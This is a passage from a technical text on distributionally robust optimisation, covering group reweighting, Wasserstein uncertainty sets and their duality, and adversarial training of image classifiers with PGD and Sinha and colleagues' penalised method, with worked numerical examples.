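For two groups, the noisy group's weight is $\tfrac12+(L_N-L_C)/(2\tau)$, or 1 if this exceeds 1. In the example, the model settles at

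$$\theta=\frac{\tau-0.1}{2\tau+1}\quad\text{for }\tau\ge0.1.$$

At $\tau=1$, this gives $\theta=0.3$, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and losses of 0.645 and 0.245. At or below $\tau=0.1$, all the weight is on the noisy group. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach equality and $\theta$ approaches 0.5. In this example, $\theta=0.5$ is also the minimum-regret solution, but only because the two excess losses are symmetric about $\theta=0.5$.

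In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) use the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal weights as the penalty, with strength $\alpha$. They classify chest scans into four diagnoses and form eight groups by diagnosis and gender. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training scans. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and average it over the diagnoses and then over the two genders.

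| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.787 |
| F1, women with squamous cell carcinoma | 0.526 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.636 | 0.316 |

Johnny and colleagues conclude that $\alpha=0.5$ gives the best balance. However, the five scores do not follow a steady pattern and all come from a validation set of 155 scans, so chance may explain much of the variation. The penalty would also have no effect on the group weights or the model if implemented exactly as written. The formula that updates the group weights does not contain $\alpha$, and the penalty depends only on those weights, so it contributes nothing to the model's gradient.

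Their update may also push weight away from the rarest group. A group that is absent from a batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight falls relative to the groups that are present. If the batches of eight were drawn at random from the 734 training scans, women with squamous cell carcinoma would appear in about 5 per cent of them, and women with adenocarcinoma (125 scans) in about 78 per cent. The rarer group would need a loss almost 15 times as high to keep its weight from falling relative to the other group's. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by sampling every group equally often.

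The usual way to choose a penalty's strength is to train a separate model for each candidate value and keep the one with the lowest worst-group validation loss. Shen and colleagues instead learn the strength during training by solving two nested problems. The inner problem fits the network's last layer to the training data with the penalised group weights. The outer problem adjusts $\tau$ and the network's other layers to minimise the worst-group loss on the validation data. They prove that this generalises about as well as an exhaustive search while requiring less computation. Because the validation data help to train the network, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy requires a third set of labelled data.

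This tuning does not solve the problem of the noisy group. If the validation labels are as noisy as the training labels, the noisy group also has the highest validation loss for every $\theta$. The solution to the outer problem would then be a $\tau$ of 0.1 or less, which puts all the weight back on that group. Tuning for the largest excess loss would avoid this, but it again requires estimating the best loss each group can reach.

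## Uncertainty sets that move the training examples

Divergence balls and group DRO only reweight the training examples. To cover images unlike any in the training data, such as those from a new scanner, the uncertainty set must let the adversary move each example to a new input, within a limit on how far the examples move.

### Couplings and the cost of moving probability

Picture two distributions as two piles of dirt with the same total mass. To turn one pile into the other, a worker needs a plan that says how much dirt goes from each place to each other place. In probability theory such a plan is a coupling of the distributions $Q$ and $P$, a joint distribution of a pair $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ alone has distribution $Q$ and $Z'$ alone has distribution $P$. A transport cost $c(z,z')$, also known as the ground cost, sets the price of moving one unit of mass from $z'$ to $z$, and staying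 put costs nothing. The distance between the distributions is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(Q,P)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(Q,P)}\mathbb E_\pi[c(Z,Z')],$$

where $\Pi(Q,P)$ is the set of all couplings. Gaspard Monge studied this problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich put it in its modern form in 1942.

The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ uses a power of an ordinary distance as the cost and then takes the root:

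$$W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(Q,P)}\mathbb E_\pi\|Z-Z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the average distance that the mass travels. Higher orders give long moves more weight, and the limit, the infinity-Wasserstein distance, depends only on the longest move in the best plan.

Suppose ten equally weighted examples lie far apart. Moving one of them by 3 units gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 at order 1, about 0.95 at order 2 and 3 at order infinity. Moving all ten by 0.3 gives 0.3 at every order. A ball of fixed radius therefore shrinks as the order rises. At order infinity, no example can move farther than the radius, which is the limit that adversarial training imposes.

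### Inputs that no training example contains

DRO with a Kullback-Leibler ball can only reweight the training examples. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this approach ignores "black swans", which are unseen outcomes with devastating consequences.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, add that a Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample, however large its radius, cannot contain the distribution that produced the data if that distribution is continuous. This is because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point. Divergence balls can still yield useful bounds through other arguments, such as Duchi and Namkoong's variance argument.

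A Wasserstein ball contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones. With order 1 and a radius of 0.3, the adversary can shift every example by 0.3, spread each one over a small region, or move 1 per cent of the probability 30 units away. Any possible input can receive some probability, but at most a share $0.3/D$ of the total can end up at distance $D$ or more from all the training examples.

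### From one search over distributions to many searches over inputs

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, and merely checking whether one of them belongs to it can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard, which rules out an efficient algorithm under standard assumptions, even between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on two points. A duality theorem avoids this computation. For continuous losses and costs and any $\rho>0$,

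$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a ball of order $p$, the cost is $\|z-z_i\|^p$ and $\rho^p$ replaces $\rho$ on the right.

The proof starts from the coupling, which spreads the mass $1/n$ of each training example $z_i$ over new inputs according to some distribution $Q_i$. The adversary's expected loss is the average of $\mathbb E_{Q_i}[\ell(\theta;Z)]$ over the examples, and its transport cost is the average of $\mathbb E_{Q_i}[c(Z,z_i)]$. The examples affect one another only through the shared budget $\rho$.

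Now charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport. A plan within the budget has a cost of at most $\rho$, so adding $\gamma$ times the unspent budget cannot lower the total:

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{Q_i}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)-\gamma\,c(Z,z_i)\big].$$

Each $Q_i$ now appears in its own term, and no constraint links it to the others. An average cannot exceed the largest value it averages over, so replacing each expectation with the maximum over single inputs $z$ gives an upper bound. This bound holds for every nonnegative multiplier and every plan within the budget, so the left side of the theorem is at most the right side.

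It remains to find a penalty per unit of transport that makes the two sides equal. Let $v(\rho)$ be the worst-case risk with budget $\rho$. If the adversary moves half of each example's mass under one plan and half under another, the budget used and the expected loss are both averages of the two plans' values. The curve $v$ is therefore concave, so a straight line touches it at $\rho$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\gamma$ be the slope of that line. With a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport and no budget limit, the adversary can achieve a penalised expected loss of at most $v(\rho)-\gamma\rho$. The highest value it can achieve is also the average of the examples' highest penalised losses, because without a limit each example can be moved independently. Hence $v(\rho)$ equals $\gamma\rho$ plus that average. The best $\gamma$ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk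 rises with the budget.

The theorem reduces the problem to a convex one in the single variable $\gamma$, with a separate search around each training example. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data, the whole problem becomes a finite convex program. Earlier methods had relied on global optimisation, which took considerable computation and could miss the worst case. For neural networks the separate searches are hard, and *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) makes them easier by fixing a large penalty $\gamma$ in advance.

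### Spending the budget on the ten examples

In the ten examples, each unit of movement raises the loss by 1 in group A and by 3 in group B. With order 1 and radius 0.3, the examples can move 3 units in total. The adversary raises the risk most by using all 3 units on group B, so the worst-case risk is 0.6 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5. It can move both group B examples by 1.5 units, which raises each loss to 5.5, or move one of them by 3 units, which raises its loss to 10. Using all 3 units on group A would give a risk of only 0.9.

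The dual gives the same answer. If $\gamma<3$, moving an example in group B raises its loss by more than the penalty, so its penalised loss grows without limit. If $\gamma\ge 3$, no move increases the penalised loss, so the penalised losses equal the original losses. The dual objective is then $0.3\gamma+0.6$, which is smallest at $\gamma=3$, where it equals 1.5.

If the inputs were limited so that no example could move more than 1 unit, moving both examples in group B that far would use 0.2 of the budget and add 0.6 to the risk. The remaining 0.1 would go to group A and add 0.1, bringing the risk to 1.3. The increase in risk per unit of extra budget falls to 1, because any extra budget could only go to group A.

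The order determines how the adversary spreads its effort. The table assumes no limits on the inputs and a radius of 0.3.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinity version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved, each example in group A | 0 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| Distance moved, each example in group B | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| Mean loss in group A | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| Mean loss in group B | 5.5 | 2.67 | 1.9 |
| Worst-case risk | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

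The mislabelled example is not singled out in any column, because its loss rises no faster than its neighbours' loss. With these uncertainty sets, an outlier is a problem only if the model's loss is steep around it.

With order 1, the adversary may also gain by splitting an example and sending a small part of it very far. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a single example at 0 and a loss that is zero up to 1 and then rises by 1 per unit. With a radius of 0.3, moving the whole example leaves the loss at zero. Sending a tenth of its mass to 3 gives an expected loss of 0.2, and sending a hundredth to 30 gives 0.29. The expected loss approaches 0.3 but never reaches it, so no worst-case distribution exists. This cannot happen if the loss is concave in the data, because moving whole examples is then at least as good as splitting them.

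### When the ball becomes a norm penalty

For a linear model, the dual reduces to a familiar form of regularisation. Suppose the model gives input $x$ the score $\theta^\top x$, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is $h(y\theta^\top x)$, where $h$ is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-t})$ or the hinge loss $\max(0,1-t)$. Both are convex, and their steepest slope has magnitude 1. Sinha and colleagues give label changes an infinite cost so that the adversary can't make them.

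Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $d\,\|\theta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ is the largest value of $\theta^\top u$ over all moves $u$ of length at most 1. If the price $\gamma$ is at least $\|\theta\|_*$, no move is profitable. If it is lower, the adversary can push an input ever farther towards the wrong side, where each unit of score adds almost 1 to the loss, and its gain has no limit. The best price is therefore $\gamma=\|\theta\|_*$, and for order 1

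$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h(y_i\theta^\top x_i)+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

The penalty depends on how distance is measured. With Euclidean distance, it is the radius times the Euclidean norm of the weights. If distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the norm is replaced by the sum of the weights' absolute values, as in the lasso, a standard method for fitting models with few non-zero weights. For weights of 3 and 4, the penalties are 5 and 7 times the radius.

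Kuhn and colleagues state a general version that replaces $\|\theta\|_*$ with the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the data. The resulting formula, average loss plus $\rho$ times the steepest slope, gives the exact worst case for order 1 if the loss is convex in the data and the inputs have no limits. In other cases, and for every higher order, it is only an upper bound. With the 1-unit limit in the ten examples, for instance, the bound is still 1.5, while the true worst case is 1.3.

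Squared error needs a different order, because its slope has no maximum and the worst case over a ball of order 1 is infinite. With order 2 and fixed targets, the worst case for linear regression is

$$\bigg(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2}+\rho\,\|\theta\|_*\bigg)^2.$$

The triangle inequality shows that no adversary can do better. To reach this value, the adversary enlarges every prediction error by the same factor. It therefore moves the examples with the largest errors the farthest, which makes outliers matter again.

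For smooth losses that are not convex, Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove a bound that depends on the slopes at the training examples. For order 2 it reads

$$\text{worst-case risk}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla\ell(z_i)\|_*^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\rho^2}{2}M,$$

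where $M$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. In the ten examples the gradients are constant, so $M=0$. The root mean square slope is $\sqrt{2.6}$, or about 1.61, and the bound equals the exact value of 1.08. When the radius is small, DRO of this kind thus resembles ERM with a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to the inputs.

For a linear classifier, DRO of order 1 gives the same model as training with a well-tuned norm penalty, because the two objectives are identical. DRO does help interpret the penalty: its strength is a distance in the space of inputs, and the choice of norm reflects which changes the user expects. No such identity is available for neural networks, and the steepest slope is usually too hard to compute exactly. Kuhn and colleagues note that finding it can be NP-hard even for some simple convex losses.

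### Choosing the radius

The first guarantees relied on a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability, so that the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived such guarantees from results on how quickly the empirical distribution converges to the true one as the sample grows.

The sample distribution converges slowly to the true one when the inputs have many dimensions. For continuous data with $m$ coordinates, where $m$ is at least 3, the order-1 distance between them typically shrinks as $n^{-1/m}$. Kuhn and colleagues add that no distribution on $n$ points can approach the true one at a faster rate. With ten coordinates, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. With 100 coordinates and a million examples, $n^{-1/m}$ is still 0.87. A ball of that size contains distributions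 that look little like the data, and a model trained to do well on all of them will be far too cautious.

Later guarantees require only that the worst-case risk exceed the true expected loss for the models that training might select, not that the ball contain the true distribution. A much smaller radius can then be enough. For a linear classifier with inputs of bounded length, a standard result in learning theory is that the true expected loss exceeds the average training loss by at most an amount roughly proportional to $\|\theta\|/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension. The DRO objective adds $\rho\,\|\theta\|$ to the training loss, so a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ covers the gap. With a million examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001. The true distribution then probably lies well outside the ball, but the bound on the loss still holds. The argument depends on the models being simple, and for a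 large neural network the corresponding bound may be too loose to be useful.

In practice, users mostly tune the radius like any other setting. They train a model for each of several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data or in cross-validation. This works for sampling error, but held-out data from the original hospital will tend to select a radius that is too small for another hospital. A user who expects a shift needs direct evidence of its size, such as pairs of images of the same patients from two scanners. The distances between the paired images give a rough scale for the radius.

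### What the transport cost has to capture

A radius is meaningful only relative to a transport cost. The cost should be low for changes that could occur in use and leave the correct answer the same, and high for changes that are implausible or alter the answer. It also depends on the units of each feature. If one feature is a patient's age in years and another is weight, recording weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the cost of a given change in weight by 1,000, so the adversary will barely change weight.

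Shafiee and colleagues describe the cost as a way to build prior knowledge into the uncertainty set. An infinite cost forbids a move, and Sinha and colleagues suggest using one to confine the adversary to a small region of an image. A local Mahalanobis cost, $(z-z_i)^\top A(z_i)(z-z_i)$, uses a different matrix $A(z_i)$ for each example, so moving in the same direction can have a low cost for one image and a high cost for another. A cost of 1 for every change, however large, turns the transport distance into the total variation distance. With a radius of 0.3, the adversary may then replace three of the ten examples with anything.

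Pixel distance is a convenient measure of how much an image has changed, but it can rate a harmless change as larger than one that alters the correct label. Consider an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, that shows a bright vertical line one pixel wide and 100 pixels tall on a black background. Shifting the line sideways by one pixel changes 200 pixels completely, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 14. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 gives a distance of about 11, and erasing a bright spot of ten pixels gives about 3. If that spot is the only sign of disease, erasing it is the only one of the three changes that alters the diagnosis, yet it has by far the smallest distance.

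This error harms training because the label stays fixed while the image changes. Any radius large enough to include the small shift also lets the adversary erase the spot, and the model then has to learn to report disease in an image that no longer shows any. A smaller radius would prevent this but leave the model unprotected against the harmless shift.

Distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained network represents its inputs, can capture content better than pixel distances do, but they also reflect the network's mistakes. If a network represents birds mainly by their backgrounds, replacing a gull with a sparrow on the same lake may change the embedding much less than moving the gull to a forest. The adversary would then change the bird and keep the background, whereas protecting against the spurious correlation requires the reverse. An adversary that moves embeddings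 directly can also reach points that correspond to no real image.

An experiment by Shafiee and colleagues gives some indication of how far examples can move within a transport ball. They computed two worst cases for an image classifier. In the first, the adversary responded to one trained model, and the altered images could deceive the algorithm but not a human. In the second, they computed the adversary's half of the saddle point, a distribution that is hard for every model in the class, and the resulting images could deceive a human too. If people misread an image, its original label may no longer be right for training.

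## Adversarial training as DRO over perturbations

Adversarial training limits how far each input may move, and the user sets the limit low enough that the original label should still be right. Researchers developed it in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that people can hardly tell from ordinary ones but that a model misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues reported them in neural networks in 2013. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested larger and more visible changes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network classified 99.2 per cent of new images correctly, but only 6.4 per cent when an attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

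Tiny changes to the numbers in an image can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose each ranges from 0 to 1, and changing one in its worst direction raises the loss by 0.05 per unit on average. Changing every number by 0.03 in its worst direction then raises the loss by about 4.6, if the loss is roughly linear over that distance.

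### The largest loss within the budget

Write $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation budget, the largest change that the adversary may make to one input. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is an attack on one example that leaves its label $y_i$ fixed, and the outer minimum trains the model on the attacked examples. For images, the norm is usually the largest change in any one pixel value, so the adversary can alter every pixel a little. Mądry and colleagues emphasise that a small value of this objective gives a guarantee, because no permitted change to an example can fool the model if the largest loss around that example is low enough.

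With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the average loss on the ten examples is 1.02, which equals the worst-case risk over the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3.

In that example the losses rise in a straight line, so the worst direction is obvious. A neural network's loss is curved, and the simplest attack treats it as straight. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss in each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

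$$x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear, this step would reach the exact maximum, and the loss would rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. With larger budgets, the loss is too curved for one step to be reliable.

### Projected gradient ascent

Mądry and colleagues use an attack with several smaller steps. Most papers call it projected gradient descent (PGD), because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. For each training example, the procedure is as follows:

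1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original input $x$.
2. Hold the model fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat the last three steps a fixed number of times, then update the model's weights with an ordinary gradient step on the altered input.

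Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping, or projection. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, prove that this update is the best move available under a linear approximation of the loss, given both the step size and the budget. The result depends on measuring both by the largest change in any pixel. With Euclidean distance, stepping and then projecting can miss the best permitted point.

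The final update treats the worst input as fixed, although it would shift as the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at a worst input gives a direction that lowers the largest loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common networks are not smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked examples fell steadily during training.

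They also tested whether the attack gets stuck at poor local maxima. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture from this that an attack using only gradients will not find much higher losses. The experiment cannot rule out isolated inputs with much higher losses that gradient ascent rarely reaches.

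Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large budget learnt to handle the narrow set of images it produces, but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each example on the correct side can be much more complicated than one that separates only the examples, so robust training needs a larger network.

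On MNIST, the attack used during training took 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it took 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on new images, in per cent.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| One-step attack | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
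| Stronger PGD | 89.3 | 45.8 |

The stronger PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Every attacked row uses the same perturbation budget, so accuracy falls only because stronger attacks find more damaging perturbations. Any attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a longer search may still find a perturbation with higher loss.

### Why this is a DRO problem

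Adversarial training perturbs each input separately, but its objective is exactly the worst-case risk over an infinity-Wasserstein ball of distributions. Staib and Jegelka made this connection in 2017, and later papers gave fuller statements and proofs.

Let the transport cost be the distance an input travels, with an infinite cost for changing a label, as before. For the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which counts only the longest move, the equivalence is then

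$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i).$$

To show that the left side is at least as large as the right, let $x_i^*$ be the worst permitted input for example $i$, and let $Q^*$ put probability $1/n$ on each pair $(x_i^*,y_i)$. The plan that sends each example to its $x_i^*$ moves none farther than $\varepsilon$, so $Q^*$ lies in the ball. The expected loss under $Q^*$ equals the right side.

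For the opposite inequality, take any distribution $Q$ in the ball. Some transport plan turns the training data into $Q$ without moving any probability farther than $\varepsilon$. As in the proof of the duality theorem, let $Q_i$ describe where the plan sends example $i$. All of its mass stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ and keeps the label $y_i$, so

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{Q_i}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i),$$

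because an average cannot exceed the largest value it averages over. The two sides are therefore equal. Unlike the duality theorem, this result needs no price on movement, because each example has its own budget.

The proof relies on two conditions. Label changes must have infinite cost, or the adversary could raise the loss by relabelling an example without moving it. A worst point must also exist for each example, which holds if the loss is continuous and the permitted inputs form a closed, bounded set. If the reference distribution is continuous instead of a list of $n$ examples, the adversary needs a measurable rule that picks a worst point for every input. Measurable means regular enough for the moved points to form a probability distribution. Weigand and colleagues prove the equivalence for general data distributions by showing that such a rule exists when the loss is continuously differentiable.

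Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, apply the equivalence to tampering with the training data. If an attacker has moved each training input by at most $\varepsilon$ and left the labels correct, the clean distribution lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the altered one, because the distance is symmetric. The adversarial objective on the altered data therefore bounds the ordinary loss on the clean data from above. If an attacker had produced the ten examples by moving each input by at most 0.3, the model's average loss on the originals would be at most 1.02. The bound can fail if the attacker moved inputs further than the trainer assumed.

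Tao and colleagues also give an example of why the defence can improve accuracy on clean data. In it, one feature predicts the label strongly and many others predict it weakly. A small shift to the training data can make all the weak features point to the wrong label. Ordinary training on the shifted data learns to use the weak features the wrong way round, while the best linear classifier for the adversarial objective ignores them and uses only the strong feature.

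### When the examples share one budget

A limit on the average movement lets the adversary concentrate that movement on some of the examples. In the ten examples, an average limit of 0.3 allowed it to put all the movement into group B and raise the risk to 1.5.

The difference can be larger still when the adversary wants as many errors as possible. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, study this case with the 0-1 loss. Let $d_i$ be the distance that example $i$ must move before the model misclassifies it, with $d_i=0$ if the model already does. The adversary chooses how much probability $v_i$ to turn into errors:

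$$\max_v\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i d_iv_i\le\rho,\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac1n.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, like filling a bag with the divisible goods that are worth the most by weight. The best strategy is to start with the examples closest to an error and continue until the budget runs out.

If the losses in the ten examples are two-class cross-entropy losses, as in the JTT example, the model already misclassifies the mislabelled example and both examples in group B. Each of the other seven has a loss of 0.2 that rises by 1 per unit, so it must move about 0.49 to reach the error threshold of 0.69. If no example may move more than 0.3, the error rate stays at 30 per cent. If the limit of 0.3 applies to the average movement instead, the adversary can move the examples by 3 units in total. That is enough to push six of the seven over the threshold, along with a small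 part of the seventh, which raises the error rate to about 91 per cent.

A model trained against this adversary has to keep its closest examples away from the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a small enough radius, the best classifier makes the fewest possible training errors and, among classifiers that do so, maximises the smallest distance from a correctly classified example to an error. For larger radii, it maximises the average distance to an error over some fraction of the examples, those with the smallest distances.

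### A price on movement instead of a budget

PGD can fail to find the worst input, so it does not give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Sinha and colleagues proposed a version of adversarial training in which the inner search provably succeeds, provided the adversary is weak enough. They fix a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost and solve

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i),\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\}.$$

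The same maximum appears in the duality theorem for Wasserstein balls, where the radius $\rho$ is given and determines the penalty coefficient on transport cost. Here the user chooses the coefficient instead, and the resulting radius for a trained model is $\hat\rho$, the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations.

Suppose the cost in the ten examples is the squared distance. If an example's loss rises by $s$ per unit of distance, moving it a distance $d$ increases its penalised loss by $sd-\gamma d^2$. This increase is largest at $d=s/(2\gamma)$, where it equals $s^2/(4\gamma)$. With $\gamma=5$, examples in group A move 0.1, for an increase of 0.05, and examples in group B move 0.3, for an increase of 0.45. The average penalised loss is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.73.

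| | Price 10 | Price 5 | Price 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved, group A | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Distance moved, group B | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average penalised loss | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Average transport cost | 0.0065 | 0.026 | 0.104 |
| Average loss after the moves | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.12 |

Halving the penalty on squared distance doubles how far each point moves, which quadruples the average squared distance. The average loss after the points move equals the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball whose radius is that average squared distance.

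### Why a high price makes the search easy

A network's loss can have many peaks as a function of its input, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared distance to the original input makes the function concave, leaving only one peak.

Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves. Along any straight line, the second derivative of the loss is at most $L$ and that of the squared distance is 2, so the second derivative of the penalised loss is at most $L-2\gamma$. With $L=4$ and $\gamma=5$, this bound is −6, so the penalised loss is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. It therefore has a single maximum, and each step of gradient ascent, with a suitable step size, reduces the remaining distance to it by at least a constant factor. With $\gamma=1$,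 the bound is 2, and the penalised loss might have several peaks. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma>L$, which is sufficient for any cost that curves at least as strongly as half the squared distance.

The argument requires a finite $L$, which the most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), does not provide. An activation function transforms the output of each unit in a network. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues use work by Katz and colleagues to show that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which replace the kink with a smooth curve.

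### Training and convergence

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw an example $z^t$ from the data.
2. Starting from $z^t$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z^t)$ to find an approximate maximum $\hat z^t$. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Update the model with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat z^t)$.

The transport cost does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the last step. The method differs from PGD training only in the search, where a penalty pulls the input back towards the original and no clipping is needed. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

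Because the search has one solution, which shifts gradually as the weights change, the penalised objective is itself smooth. Sinha and colleagues use this to prove convergence even when the loss is not convex in the weights. Let $F$ be the expected penalised loss, $\Delta$ the amount by which it initially exceeds its lowest value, and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of the gradients. If each inner search comes within $e$ of its maximum, then with a suitable step size

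$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,e.$$

Here $L_{\theta z}$ measures how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves, and $L_\phi$ measures how fast the gradient of $F$ changes. The $1/\sqrt T$ rate is the same as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth, non-convex loss. Imperfect searches add a fixed error that more training does not remove. Both $L_\phi$ and the last term grow as $\gamma$ approaches $L$ from above, which weakens the bound. As with other non-convex results, the guarantee is only for a stationary point.

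### The certificate

For any price $\gamma$, the duality theorem gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk at every radius. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the training data to the true distribution $P$. For losses with a fixed upper limit on their size, with high probability and for all models, radii and prices at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+r_n,$$

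where $r_n$ covers sampling error and shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

For the ten examples at $\gamma=5$, leaving out $r_n$, the bound is the straight line $0.73+5\rho$. At the radius the adversary reaches, 0.026, the bound is 0.86, which equals the exact worst-case risk for the training data. At other radii it is too high. For example, at $\rho=0.09$, which corresponds to an order-2 Wasserstein radius of 0.3, the bound is 1.18 and the exact value is 1.08. A smaller $\gamma$ would give a tighter bound at that radius, but for a neural network the inner search might become unreliable.

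The sampling term is the weak part of the guarantee. It grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, this factor is about 4, before constants that may make it larger. A bound of that size is not very informative for a classifier whose typical loss is well below 1. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit it from their plots.

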